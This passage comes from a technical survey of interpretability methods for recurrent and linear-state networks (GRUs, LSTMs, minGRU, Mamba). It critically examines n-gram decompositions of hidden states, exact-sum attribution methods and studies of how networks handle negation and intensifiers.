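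For an n-gram reading, the most relevant network is one whose new content and gates depend only on the current token. In a single such layer, the part of the sum that starts at token $j$ depends only on tokens $j$ to $t$. The cell then follows the update of an input switched affine network, with the diagonal matrix $\mathrm{diag}[f(x)]$ and the vector $i(x) \odot W_c x$. The network matched the LSTM on the medium language model, but was 4.1 points worse on the large one and 1.2 BLEU points worse in translation. On a parsing benchmark it scored 87.96, within the LSTM's range of 88.05 ± 0.33. A network trained this way from the start can evidently do without most of the context dependence, but an LSTM that has the extra connections may still use them.

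### Linearising a network along its own run

Any recurrent network has an exact linear sum if the matrices may depend on the text. For an Elman network, let $a_t = Wx_t + Uh_{t-1}$ be the input to the tanh, and let $s_t = \tanh(a_t)/a_t$, entry by entry, with the value 1 where $a_t$ is zero. Then

$$h_t = \mathrm{diag}[s_t]\,U h_{t-1} + \mathrm{diag}[s_t]\,W x_t.$$

This is the original update rewritten, so unrolling it gives parts that add up exactly to the hidden state. But $s_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, so the matrix for a given token changes with the tokens before it. In gated networks, one can similarly hold each gate at the value it took during the run.

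The ratio $\tanh(a)/a$ is only one choice. Another is to multiply the previous state by the Jacobian at the actual state, and to credit whatever is left to the current token. For "not good" in the one-unit network with $u = 0.8$, the hidden state is 0.56, and four rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Part for "not" | Part for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the state at each step | −0.46 | 1.02 |
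| Ratio $\tanh(a)/a$ | −0.33 | 0.89 |
| Jacobian at the actual state | −0.25 | 0.81 |
| $H(\text{not good}) - H(\text{good})$ for "not", and $H(\text{good})$ for "good" | −0.20 | 0.76 |

Every row adds up to exactly 0.56. Deleting "good" lowers the state by 1.02, which matches the top row, and deleting "not" raises it by 0.20, which matches the bottom row. No exact split can match both deletions, because $-0.20$ and $1.02$ add up to 0.82. An exact sum is therefore weak evidence for a split, and preferring one split over another requires other grounds.

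The same approach works outside recurrent networks. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the hidden states of Transformers into parts that add up exactly, by holding the attention weights and the activations of the feed-forward neurons at their actual values. It divides each neuron's output among the tokens' parts using a softmax over the inputs they supply to the neuron, so a part that supplies no input still receives a positive share, because $e^0 = 1$.

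The evidence for their method is experimental. Masking the tokens it ranked highest lowered Llama-2-13b's probability of the correct answer more than masking those ranked highest by gradient and attention methods. When they kept only the highest-ranked tokens, the methods were comparable. They also used the parts to find misleading tokens in prompts containing false information. Masking these tokens raised Llama-2-7b's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 10% to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier masking method. On another set, the earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models they tested.

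### Recurrent layers with linear updates

Linear updates have become common again for reasons of speed. Affine maps can be composed in any grouping, so a computer can combine the maps for different stretches of a text in parallel, whereas a GRU has to take one step at a time. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, simplified the GRU and the LSTM until this was possible. Their minGRU is

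$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t), \qquad \tilde h_t = W_h x_t, \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t,$$

with biases omitted. The gate and the candidate see only the current input, and the tanh is gone. The minLSTM has separate forget and input gates, $h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde h_t$, and no separate cell. For sequences of 4,096 tokens, a training step of the minGRU was 1,324 times faster than one of an ordinary GRU.

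In a single minGRU layer, the token vector is $g(x) = z(x) \odot \tilde h(x)$ and the token matrix is $A(x) = \mathrm{diag}[1 - z(x)]$. The context sum equals the hidden state, and its components are context-independent. A table with two vectors per token is enough to compute them.

Diagonal matrices with entries between 0 and 1 can only shrink what is already in a unit, not reverse its sign or move it to another unit. A layer with such matrices can still express negation by using several units. Suppose "not" writes 0.5 into one unit and −0.5 into another, and the readout adds the two. On its own, "not" scores 0. If "good" keeps 10% of the first unit and 90% of the second, the component for "not good" scores −0.4. If "bad" keeps 90% of the first and 10% of the second, the component for "not bad" scores 0.4.

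One layer is often not enough, however. Feng and colleagues tested the networks on selective copying, where a network has to reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore the filler between them:

| Layers | minGRU | minLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 96.0% |

They attribute the jump to the gates. A gate in the first layer depends on only one token, but a gate in the second layer takes the first layer's state as input, so it depends on all the tokens so far.

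### Why stacking breaks the sum over tokens

The same change that improves the performance ends the exact reading in terms of n-grams. Write $h^{(1)}_t$ for the first layer's state, which is the second layer's input. The second layer computes

$$h^{(2)}_t = A(h^{(1)}_t)\,h^{(2)}_{t-1} + g(h^{(1)}_t).$$

This unrolls into an exact sum over positions, and the part for positions $i$ to $t$ depends only on $h^{(1)}_i, \dots, h^{(1)}_t$. But $h^{(1)}_i$ depends on every token up to $i$, so the second layer's part for "good film" also depends on the tokens before "good".

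Splitting the second layer's input into first-layer components does not help, because $g$ is not additive. In a one-unit minGRU layer whose weights are both 1, $g(y) = y\,\sigma(y)$. If two n-grams each contribute 1 to $y$, then $g(2) = 1.76$, while $g(1) + g(1) = 1.46$. The remaining 0.30 depends on both n-grams together. The matrices $A(h^{(1)}_t)$ are not additive in $h^{(1)}_t$ either. Holding all gates at their actual values restores an exact sum over the original tokens, but this linearises the network only for that run, and the weights depend on the whole text.

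Stacking also limits what can be concluded from the ablations of Levy and colleagues. Their Penn Treebank models have two layers, and their translation encoder stacks layers that read in both directions. In the network that scored a perplexity of 83.3, the second-layer gates therefore depend indirectly on earlier words, so the score does not measure how well a network with context-independent parts performs.

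### Mamba and its hidden attention

Mamba is the best-known of the recent models with linear state updates. It belongs to the family of state-space models, which began as discretised linear differential equations. For each channel, that is, each entry of the layer's input vector, it computes

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $\bar A_t$ is diagonal and the layer computes all three coefficients from its current input. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this recurrence into

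$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\,\bar A_i \bar A_{i-1} \cdots \bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j.$$

They call the table of numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ hidden attention because each one gives the weight of position $j$ in the output at position $i$, as an attention weight does in a Transformer. Each weight depends only on the layer's inputs from $j$ to $i$. The parts are exact and context-independent relative to those inputs, but after the first block, the inputs come from earlier blocks that have already mixed the tokens.

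There are also too many tables to inspect. A small Mamba model for images has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable Transformer has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues average the tables over channels and multiply the averages across layers, adding the identity matrix each time to represent the connection that skips the layer. The result no longer adds up to the network's output.

They tested three versions by masking pixels in ImageNet images and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. A good explanation gives a small area when the most relevant pixels are masked first and a large area when the least relevant are masked first.

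| Version | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged tables | 17.3 | 34.0 |
| Tables multiplied across layers | 18.8 | 41.9 |
| Tables weighted by gradients | 16.6 | 39.6 |

The version that did best when the least relevant pixels were removed first did worst when the most relevant were removed first. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) followed up with *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, which included more of each block's parts in the attention tables and extended the method to RWKV and other gated recurrent networks. They report better results than the earlier formulation for Mamba gave.

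Even inside one block, the split by token is not exact. Before the recurrence, Mamba mixes each position with a few preceding ones by a convolution and then applies $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$, which is not additive, as in the one-unit minGRU example. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) compared several additive substitutes, including first- and second-order Taylor expansions around zero. Applying SiLU to each token's share separately gave the smallest error in every layer. Its error still grew with depth, averaging 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third.

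They then removed the SiLU and trained the network further, which made the split exact. The effect on their measurements was tiny:

| Network | Error, last third of the layers | Alignment error | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with SiLU | 0.57 | 0.47 | 83.4 |
| With SiLU, after further training | 0.54 | 0.46 | 83.6 |
| Without SiLU | 0.00 | 0.46 | 83.3 |

Alignment error measures disagreement with reference links between source words and translated words. Here, an automatic aligner supplied the links. Eliminating the approximation error did not change alignment error beyond the effect of the further training. However, alignment error is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the links show which words correspond, not which words the network used.

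Pitorro and Treviso's copying experiment is a better test, because a network cannot reproduce a random token without using the position where the token appeared. They trained small models to repeat strings of 50 tokens and checked whether each method's scores pick out the copied positions. On Mamba-2, their approximate split reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, and hidden attention reached 0.79. On the original Mamba, the gap was small, 0.88 against 0.84. They took the scores from the layer where they had seen each model copy, so the test does not show that the method can find that layer unaided.

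### Exact sums in tests of faithfulness

Two methods from 2026 let us compare exactness with faithfulness more directly. One of them, *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), explains video classifiers built from Mamba layers. In each block, one scan runs backwards through the clip and ends at a special class token, which the network uses to make its prediction. With the coefficients fixed at their actual values, the state at that token is exactly a sum of parts, one for each input position.

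To get from the state to the logit, READ passes each part through the block's output gate, corrects for the convolution, and projects the result onto a direction that represents the effect on the class logit. Trędowicz and colleagues describe the score as a first-order estimate because it does not account for how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones.

READ was tested by restoring the highest-ranked regions of a masked clip, and separately by removing them from the full clip. The score is the difference between the areas under the two prediction curves, and higher is better. The main competing method, MambaLRP, passes relevance backwards from the output through every layer. Each cell below gives READ's score and then MambaLRP's, for a small model on three video datasets.

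| What the method ranks | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | 0.154 / 0.184 | 0.144 / 0.139 | 0.298 / 0.253 |
| Patches within each frame | 0.364 / 0.451 | 0.433 / 0.536 | 0.467 / 0.564 |
| Patches across the whole clip | 0.390 / 0.474 | 0.452 / 0.547 | 0.547 / 0.610 |

Random rankings scored about −0.03. READ is far better than chance and needs only one forward pass, but it lost seven of the nine comparisons, so its exact decomposition of the hidden state did not make it the more faithful method overall.

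Another experiment suggests why splitting the state may miss something. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the network while holding some internal quantities at their values from a different clip. When they held only the output gates, which multiply each block's output and lie outside the recurrence, the network predicted the other clip's class in 88% of pairs on one dataset and 92% on another. When they held all the coefficients of the recurrence but not the gates, it did so in 2% and 0%. They used 40 pairs per dataset and a single architecture. They take the result as support for READ, which keeps the gates at their actual values. But READ doesn't credit any token for setting the gates, which largely determine the class.

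*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that exactness proves little. It explains an image classifier from the same family by dividing up the difference between the classifier's logits for an image and for a reference input, such as random noise. The network multiplies many quantities that all depend on the input, so the difference contains interactions between factors, much like the products of two n-gram components in a second-order expansion. MambaLIFT splits each interaction between two factors equally between them, and uses a similar rule for products of three. The parts add up to the logit difference to within about one part in ten million.

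Kakati and Puhan then changed one rule at a time and compared the resulting maps of the image with the original by rank correlation:

| Change to the method | Share of the logit difference recovered | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|
| Group the three factors differently | 100% | 0.995 to 0.997 |
| Give each interaction to the factor that changes last | 100% | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Carry the state with its actual coefficients | 100% | 0.94 |
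| Carry the state with the reference's coefficients | 100% | 0.54 |
| Drop the interactions in the three-factor products | −0.7% | 0.15 |

Four of these changes keep the sum exact, and one of the four gives a substantially different map. The choice of reference matters even more, since replacing a reference image of average colour with a black one left the sum exact, but the two maps had a correlation of only 0.11. The last row gives a reason for caution about first-order methods, because in this network the interactions in a single type of product account for the whole logit difference.

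How well a method's parts added up to the logit also didn't determine how well it ranked pixels. Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the average colour, in order of relevance and in reverse order, and measured the gap between the two logit curves, where a larger gap means a better ranking. On the smaller of two models, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88, although the sum of MambaLRP's parts typically missed the logit by 31%. Integrated gradients, which in theory also adds up exactly, scored 2.54 with the same noise references. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP was smaller on the larger model, and the two methods scored similarly on both models when Kakati and Puhan blurred pixels instead.

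Finally, they checked the parts assigned to the network's internal mechanisms by resetting each mechanism to its reference value. The correlation between a mechanism's part and the resulting drop in the logit was 0.29 for the content entering the recurrence and −0.11 for the memory carried from earlier positions. With noise references, memory's part of the exact sum was 30% of the logit difference, but resetting the memory throughout the network raised the logit by 29% of the difference on average, rather than lowering it by 30%.

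## Experiments on the n-gram components

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) plotted the hidden units of neural text models and saw them respond to negation and intensification. Several years later, Sun and Lu investigated whether n-gram components explain that response. They read components out of trained networks and also trained new networks whose state consists only of components.

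### Polarity scores and the adjective test

To turn a component into a single number, Sun and Lu multiply it by the classifier's own readout vector $w$:

$$s_{i:t} = w^\top v_{i:t}.$$

This is the polarity score of the n-gram from token $i$ to token $t$. A positive score pushes the prediction towards the positive class. The scores of all n-grams ending at token $t$ sum to the context polarity score, which is the logit the readout would produce from the context sum, apart from any bias.

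They trained their models on SST-2 and picked 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives from its vocabulary. A positive adjective had to be more than three times as frequent in positive training items as in negative ones, and a separate sentiment tool had to classify it as positive. Negative adjectives had to meet the reverse conditions. The procedure found "nice", "enjoyable", "bad" and "tedious", but it also classed "ecological" and "controversial" as positive. The adjectives alone have scores with the expected signs, which is unsurprising given how they were selected.

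To see how "not" changes an adjective's score, Sun and Lu compared each adjective's unigram score, $w^\top g(\text{good})$, with its bigram component's score, $w^\top A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$. The table covers ordinary networks, component-only networks (which they trained from scratch with the context sum as their state) and several baselines. "GRU form" means a component-only network that computes $A$ and $g$ by the GRU's formulas, and the other forms are named the same way.

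| Model | What the score for "not bad" covers | Does "not" reverse negative adjectives? |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, LSTM | Bigram component only | Generally yes |
| GRU form, LSTM form | Bigram component only | Generally yes |
| GRU form and LSTM form, longest n-gram only | Whole state | Generally yes |
| Elman form | Bigram component only | No |
| Product of word matrices | Whole phrase | Poorly |
| Sums of separately weighted word vectors | Whole phrase | Poorly |
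| Transformer | Whole phrase | Poorly |

Negation is easier to handle with positive adjectives because "not" occurs mostly in negative texts. A model can lower the score of "good" by giving "not" a negative score, but this also makes "not bad" more negative than "bad".

The Elman form's failure fits its formula. Its token matrices cannot change sign from one token to another, which makes it hard to treat "good" and "bad" in opposite ways. Sun and Lu also built a variant with

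$$A(x) = 0.25\,\mathrm{diag}[\tanh(Wx)]\,M + 0.5\,I, \qquad g(x) = \tanh(W'x),$$

where $W$, $M$ and $W'$ are separate learned matrices. This variant handled negative adjectives better than the Elman form. They conclude that the network needs a more expressive $A$. The variant differs in two ways, however. Its row factors can be negative, and it also copies half of the old state at every step, which makes training easier. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

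### A reversed component is not a reversed phrase

For a GRU, the network's judgement of "not good" depends on the sum of two scores, one for "good" and one for the component that starts at "not". A component with the opposite sign from the adjective may therefore only weaken it. The one-unit GRU that served above to illustrate the update-gate term is an example. With a readout weight of 1, its scores are:

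| Adjective | Adjective alone | Bigram component with "not" | Context polarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| bad | −0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 |

Both components have the opposite sign from their adjective, so this GRU would pass the adjective test, but it would still classify "not good" as positive and "not bad" as negative. The bigram component reverses a phrase's sentiment only if it is opposite in sign to the unigram component and larger in magnitude.

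The comparison with the baselines is therefore uneven. Sun and Lu scored the whole phrase in the Transformer and in the models that add up word vectors, because no single part of those representations stands for the bigram. The total score had to change sign in those models, while in the GRU and LSTM only the bigram component had to have the right sign. The networks that keep only the longest n-gram are a fairer comparison, because their whole state after "not bad" is the bigram component. These networks did capture negation, so matrix products can reverse the sentiment of a whole phrase.

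The test also uses phrases for which the approximation should be unusually good, because a two-word phrase that starts from the zero state has only one remainder. In a long review, the state is already far from zero when "not good" appears, and the adjective test does not show whether the phrase's component still describes its effect there.

### "Very" and "never loses"

To study intensifiers, Sun and Lu used SST-5, whose labels show both the direction and the strength of a sentiment. They converted the five labels to numbers from −2 to 2 and trained the models to predict the number. In preliminary tests, every model handled "very" substantially worse than "not". They suspect this is because the training data contains "not" 4,601 times and "very" only 1,729 times.

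They then trained the component-only networks differently, giving the readout the average of the context sums at all positions instead of only the last sum. This connects n-grams in the middle of a text more directly to the text's label. After the change, putting "very" before an adjective generally strengthened the adjective's score. This improvement does not confirm that the imbalance caused the problem, because the change left the word counts as they were.

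The plots for this experiment come from the GRU form, not an ordinary GRU. They show context polarity scores, which measure the whole phrase. Sun and Lu say that by this stricter measure "not" will likely "weaken" an adjective's polarity, whereas they describe the SST-2 components as reversed.

Sun and Lu also used the GRU form to score an example sentence containing "never loses". In it, "never" alone has a strongly negative score and "loses" alone has a strongly positive one. The n-grams that start at "never" and end at a later word mostly have positive scores. They regard this as a sign that the components are highly interpretable.

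"Loses" is not a positive word in English, though it may often occur in praise such as "never loses its charm". If "loses" already has a high score, the network needs no negation to score "never loses" as positive. This example also differs from the pattern for adjectives, where a negator in front of a positive word produces a negative component. The network may have just learned that this phrase is praise. If so, the scores could still be faithful to the network, but they would be evidence of a memorised phrase rather than a general rule for negation.

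### Networks made of components alone

Component-only networks use only the first-order formulas, so the GRU form has no matrix corresponding to $U_r$ and the LSTM form has none corresponding to $U_f$. Sun and Lu train these networks from random weights, without reusing weights from an ordinary trained network.

They also train a version that keeps only the longest n-gram component, $v_{1:t}$, and drops the rest of the sum. Besides sentiment analysis and language modelling, they use two further tasks:

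- Relation classification: naming the relation between two marked nouns in a sentence, with ten classes.
- Entity recognition: finding the names of people, organisations, places and other entities in news text. Here the networks read each sentence in both directions.

The score for both is F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. The table gives averages over three runs, or five for language modelling. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity.

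| Test set | GRU | GRU form | GRU form, longest only | LSTM | LSTM form | LSTM form, longest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 84.9 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 84.9 |
| AG-news, accuracy | 91.6 | 91.3 | 84.4 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 86.5 |
| IMDB, accuracy | 87.2 | 89.6 | 50.2 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 50.2 |
| Relation classification, F1 | 62.2 | 59.7 | 52.6 | 61.3 | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Entity recognition, F1 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 46.6 |
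| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 110.1 | 111.1 | 138.8 | 109.8 | 113.2 | 117.0 |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 136.8 | 140.2 | 160.0 | 140.4 | 142.5 | 145.7 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 113.3 | 115.2 | failed | 112.4 | 112.6 | failed |

The full component-only networks do about as well as the ordinary ones on SST-2, AG-news and entity recognition. On SST-2, the GRU form's lead of 0.4 points is about seven of the 1,821 test items, and each model's score varied by about that much between runs. On relation classification, the component-only networks are clearly worse, by 2.5 points for the GRU form and 5.1 for the LSTM form.

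In language modelling, the ordinary networks do better in every comparison, usually by a small margin. Sun and Lu suggest that the higher-order terms of the ordinary networks contain extra information that helps predict the next word. These were weak language models by the standards of the time, and the gap might be larger between stronger ones, as it was in Levy and colleagues' ablations.

The Elman form is a partial exception to the good results. It scored higher than the ordinary Elman network on SST-2 (80.8 against 79.7) and entity recognition (61.7 against 58.6), but it failed to train on AG-news and IMDB, where the ordinary network scored 87.5 and 66.7. This may be because the tanh in an ordinary Elman network keeps every entry of the state between −1 and 1, while nothing bounds the state of the component-only version. The two networks' published scores for relation classification are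 identical, including the variation between runs, and the same figures appear for another model on entity recognition. At least one of these entries is probably a copying error.

### Which results depend on n-grams

High accuracy on IMDB or AG-news is only weak evidence for n-gram components, because a baseline with no interactions between words also does well on both. The baseline multiplies each recent word's vector by a matrix for its position and adds the results. It reached 88.0% on IMDB, beating the ordinary GRU, and 90.0% on AG-news, 1.6 points below the GRU.

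SST-2 is more informative. The same baseline scored 80.4 on it, and another that multiplies by one shared matrix for each step of distance scored 82.0. The GRU and LSTM forms scored about 85, so giving each word its own matrix added at least three points. Sun and Lu attribute the difference between datasets to the many negations and similar constructions in SST-2.

When the network uses only the longest n-gram, its accuracy on IMDB falls to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. The failure probably lies in training, because the network has learned nothing at all, while even a model that ignores word order can do well on IMDB. The network's state after $t$ words is a product of $t-1$ matrices and one vector, and over a long review such a product easily shrinks to zero or explodes. Sun and Lu instead take the result as confirmation that a network needs n-grams of many lengths.

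In principle, the longest component can hold much of the information in the full sum, because every later word still acts on it through a matrix. If one hidden unit keeps a constant value, the matrix product recovers a sum, much as it does with the bordered matrices of Yessenalina and Cardie. This may be why the LSTM form's perplexity on the Penn Treebank is only 3.8 points worse when it keeps only the longest component.

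### The limits of retraining as evidence

If a component-only network performs as well as a GRU, the components are sufficient for the task, but the GRU itself may not rely on them. On IMDB, the GRU form of the component-only network beat the GRU by 2.4 points, so their predictions certainly differed.

A more direct test would compute the context sum at the end of each review without changing the trained GRU, apply the GRU's own readout to it, and count how often the predicted class changes. Sun and Lu extract context sums from trained networks but don't report this count. Their one-step errors are consistent with many changed predictions or very few.

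Sun and Lu also treated the two kinds of network differently in the sentiment experiments, where they applied spectral normalisation to the ordinary networks. This may have reduced those networks' performance, as well as making them easier to approximate.

Another complication is that the SST-2 training set includes labelled phrases from the parse trees. It has 98,794 items, but *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and Lu, 2023) counts only 6,920 whole sentences with positive or negative labels in the same treebank. More than nine in ten training items are therefore phrases, and some short negations may have had their own labels. If "not good" was among them, training lowered its score directly, and the network did not have to infer its meaning from longer texts. Sun and Lu report results for all 120 adjectives together, but splitting them into those that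 follow "not" in the training data and those that never do could show whether the networks learned a general rule.

Several of the most readable results also come from component-only networks: the plots for "very", the "never loses" example, and a map in which 2,188 news phrases form four clusters by topic. In these networks the sum is exact by design, so the scores have no approximation error and can't be used to estimate that error in an ordinary GRU.

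### Negation as a temporary detour

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied negation in trained networks without using n-grams. In their GRU, trained on Yelp reviews with one label each, positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions along the line of near-fixed points that stores the running sentiment. That mechanism ignores word order, but the network also uses order, since shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered its accuracy by about four percentage points, close to the level of a bag-of-words classifier.

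To find the missing mechanism, they searched for words that change how the network processes the next word. Starting from a point on the line, they fed in each of the 10,000 most common words and measured how much it changed the Jacobian with respect to the input (the input Jacobian). Most words changed it very little. The words that changed it most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning".

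These modifier words push the state off the line, and it drifts back over the next five to ten tokens. Until it returns, the network responds differently to sentiment words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured this with 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. "The" barely changed the effects of these words. "Extremely" strengthened the effects of both groups, while "not" lowered the effect of positive words and strongly raised that of negative ones.

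Two directions account for 96.2% of the variation among the states that follow modifiers. In the plane they span, states after negators lie towards one side and states after intensifiers towards the other. Displacements along the two directions fade with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so about 2% and 10% remain after ten tokens. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say the effect of a modifier lasts for tens of tokens, which seems too long given these figures.

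At every step of every test review, they then removed the part of the trained network's state that lay in the modifier directions and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy fell to about the level for shuffled reviews. Removing the same number of random directions had a negligible effect. The trained network therefore needs the modifier directions to use context, which retraining a different network could not have shown.

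### A bag of words with modifiers

If this account is right, adding modifiers to a bag-of-words classifier should recover most of what the GRU gains from word order. An ordinary bag of words gives each word $x$ a weight $\beta(x)$ and adds up the weights. The extended version has the form

$$b + \sum_t \left[\beta(x_t) + \sum_{p=1}^{3} m_p(t)\,\beta_p(x_t)\right],$$

where $m_p(t)$ is the fading effect of any modifiers before position $t$, and $\beta_p(x)$ says how much word $x$ responds to them. The model has 400 modifier words, each with its own strength and rate of decay. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo chose three sets of extra weights because three terms had captured nearly all of the changes in the GRU's input Jacobian.

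| Model | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Modifiers rescale the ordinary word weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| Modifiers have separate weights for each word | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| The same, with effects at the beginning and end | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| Elman network | 92.96% | 89.55% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |

On Yelp, the fullest version recovers 91% of the GRU's advantage over the bag of words. Letting modifiers rescale the ordinary weights recovers only about half of that advantage, so "not" has to affect different words to different degrees. On IMDB, the GRU is barely better than the bag of words, and the extended baseline beats it. The LSTM does outperform the bag of words there, and the extended baseline recovers 60% of its advantage.

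The effects at the beginning and end of a review come from separate mechanisms. The GRU's learned starting state acts like an intensifier for the first few words. Words near the end also count for more, because each word's effect on the readout starts out large and takes about 50 tokens to settle. Disabling these mechanisms in the trained network lowered test accuracy by only 0.17 and 0.05 percentage points, respectively.

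Like a component-only network, the extended baseline is a newly trained model, so its accuracy alone cannot show how the GRU works. The case for it as an account of the GRU also rests on the intervention, which shows that the GRU uses the modifier directions, and on the measurements that determined the baseline's form.

### Where the two accounts agree

Both accounts score "not good" as the score of "good" plus a correction that depends on both words. In Sun and Lu's formula, the correction is $w^\top A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$. In the extended bag of words, it is the lingering strength of "not" multiplied by the extra weight of "good". The correction need not be proportional to the score of "good". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo point out that linguistic research also favours an additive model of negation over one that multiplies the original sentiment by a factor.

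The two studies also agree that gated networks handle negation and Elman networks do not. On Yelp, the Elman network was less accurate than the bag-of-words model, and shuffling the words hardly affected its accuracy. Sun and Lu attribute the Elman network's failure on negation to the limited form of its token matrix, whereas Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that Elman networks are hard to train, since in theory they could implement the same mechanism as gated ones.

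The Yelp results address part of the objection about labelled phrases. Each Yelp review has only one label, and the GRU still learned to handle "not", so networks can learn negation without labels for short phrases. The same network also learned intensifiers well from about 500,000 training reviews, which is consistent with Sun and Lu's suggestion that "very" appeared too rarely in their models' training data.

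The accounts differ more over long texts. Suppose a review contains "awesome" followed by 200 more tokens. In Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's account, the word moves the state along the line, and the state stays there until other sentiment words move it. In the context sum, the same influence is part of the component for a 201-gram. If the later tokens' matrices all preserve the direction of the line, that component's score will hardly depend on the 200 tokens after "awesome". Calling it the score of a 201-gram is correct by definition, but it suggests an interaction among 201 tokens when the network is only retaining the effect of one. For negation, the relevant n-grams should be short, since the effect of a modifier mostly disappears within ten tokens.

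Expanding around the zero state may also matter. In Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's GRU, the learned starting state lay far from the line and exaggerated the sentiment of the first words. If another network's zero state has a similar effect, components calculated there will overstate the influence of words in the middle of a text. Nobody has checked this for the networks in Sun and Lu's experiments.

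### How training produces bigram features

No later study seems to have tested Sun and Lu's components on trained recurrent networks. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) uses Taylor expansions to isolate chosen parts of a model's computation and discusses the revived interest in n-gram models, but it studies Transformers rather than recurrent networks. Sun and Lu's group returned to n-grams in a 2023 study of training, asking which statistical patterns in the data can change a model's score for a word or phrase.

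They use the neural tangent kernel, a function $\Theta(x', x)$ that says how much a training step on text $x$ changes the score of text $x'$. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and $m$ training texts, the score $s(x')$ changes over training time $\tau$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\,s(x')}{d\tau} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)} \sigma\big({-y\,s(x)}\big)\; y\;\Theta(x', x).$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,s(x))$ is largest for texts that the model still gets wrong. In general the kernel changes as the weights change, but it becomes constant as the width of the network goes to infinity. One can then read off which training texts affect a given word or phrase. Sun and colleagues work this out for simple versions of several architectures:

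| Model | What it learns to associate with a label |
|---|---|
| Word-by-word network, convolutional network, self-attention | Single tokens |
| Linear recurrent network with one shared matrix | Single tokens at a given distance from the end |
| Matrix-vector model | Bigrams |

The matrix-vector model sums one term for each adjacent pair of words, the entry-by-entry product of the two words' vectors. Its kernel for a bigram is proportional to the number of times that exact bigram occurs in the training text. The linear recurrent network also multiplies vectors by a matrix, but it uses the same matrix for every token and learns no bigrams. This supports the view that a recurrent network needs token-dependent matrices to represent phrases, as the weaker baselines on SST-2 had suggested.

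To check the theory, Sun and colleagues trained models with a width of 64 on the treebank with labelled phrases, and repeated the test with "not". Self-attention correctly lowered the scores of positive adjectives, but it also lowered the scores of negative ones. In this training set, "not" occurs 2,086 times in negative items and 813 times in positive ones, so it acquires a negative score, and adding that to the score of "bad" makes the total more negative. The convolutional network and a full Transformer behaved similarly. The matrix-vector model correctly raised the scores of negative adjectives.

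The study does not analyse GRUs or LSTMs, and its matrix-vector model isn't recurrent, but the model's kernel is relevant to the adjective test. If a bigram never occurs in the training data, its kernel with every training text is zero, so its score never changes during training. In the infinite-width limit, the model therefore learns "not bad" only from examples of "not bad", not from "not terrible" or "not boring". A network of ordinary width can generalise between such phrases by giving similar words similar embeddings. A test on unseen negations would measure whether it does, but the phrases in this training set again include labelled negations.

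## Splitting the hidden state by phrase with contextual decomposition

The sum of n-gram components has no separate term for a phrase that ends before the current token. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, can score such a phrase by dividing the hidden state into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else.

### Phrases built from word scores

An earlier method scored single words and joined them into phrases. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, start from the fact that an LSTM's memory cell is zero before the first token. After $T$ tokens, the logit for class $k$ is therefore a sum with one term for each token:

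$$w_k^\top h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_k^\top\left[o_T \odot \left(\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})\right)\right],$$

where $w_k$ is the readout's weight vector for the class. Murdoch and Szlam take the exponential of each term, so their word scores multiply instead of adding, and a score of 1 means no effect.

These scores ignore later forget gates. Suppose that in one unit, "good" raises the cell from 0 to 0.8, and the next token adds nothing while its forget gate cuts the cell to 0.08. Before the output gate and the readout, "good" gets $\tanh(0.8) = 0.66$ and the next token gets −0.58, although only a tenth of what "good" added is left in the cell. Murdoch and Szlam therefore define an adjusted score that first multiplies each cell state by all later forget gates, which gives 0.08 to "good" and 0 to the next token.

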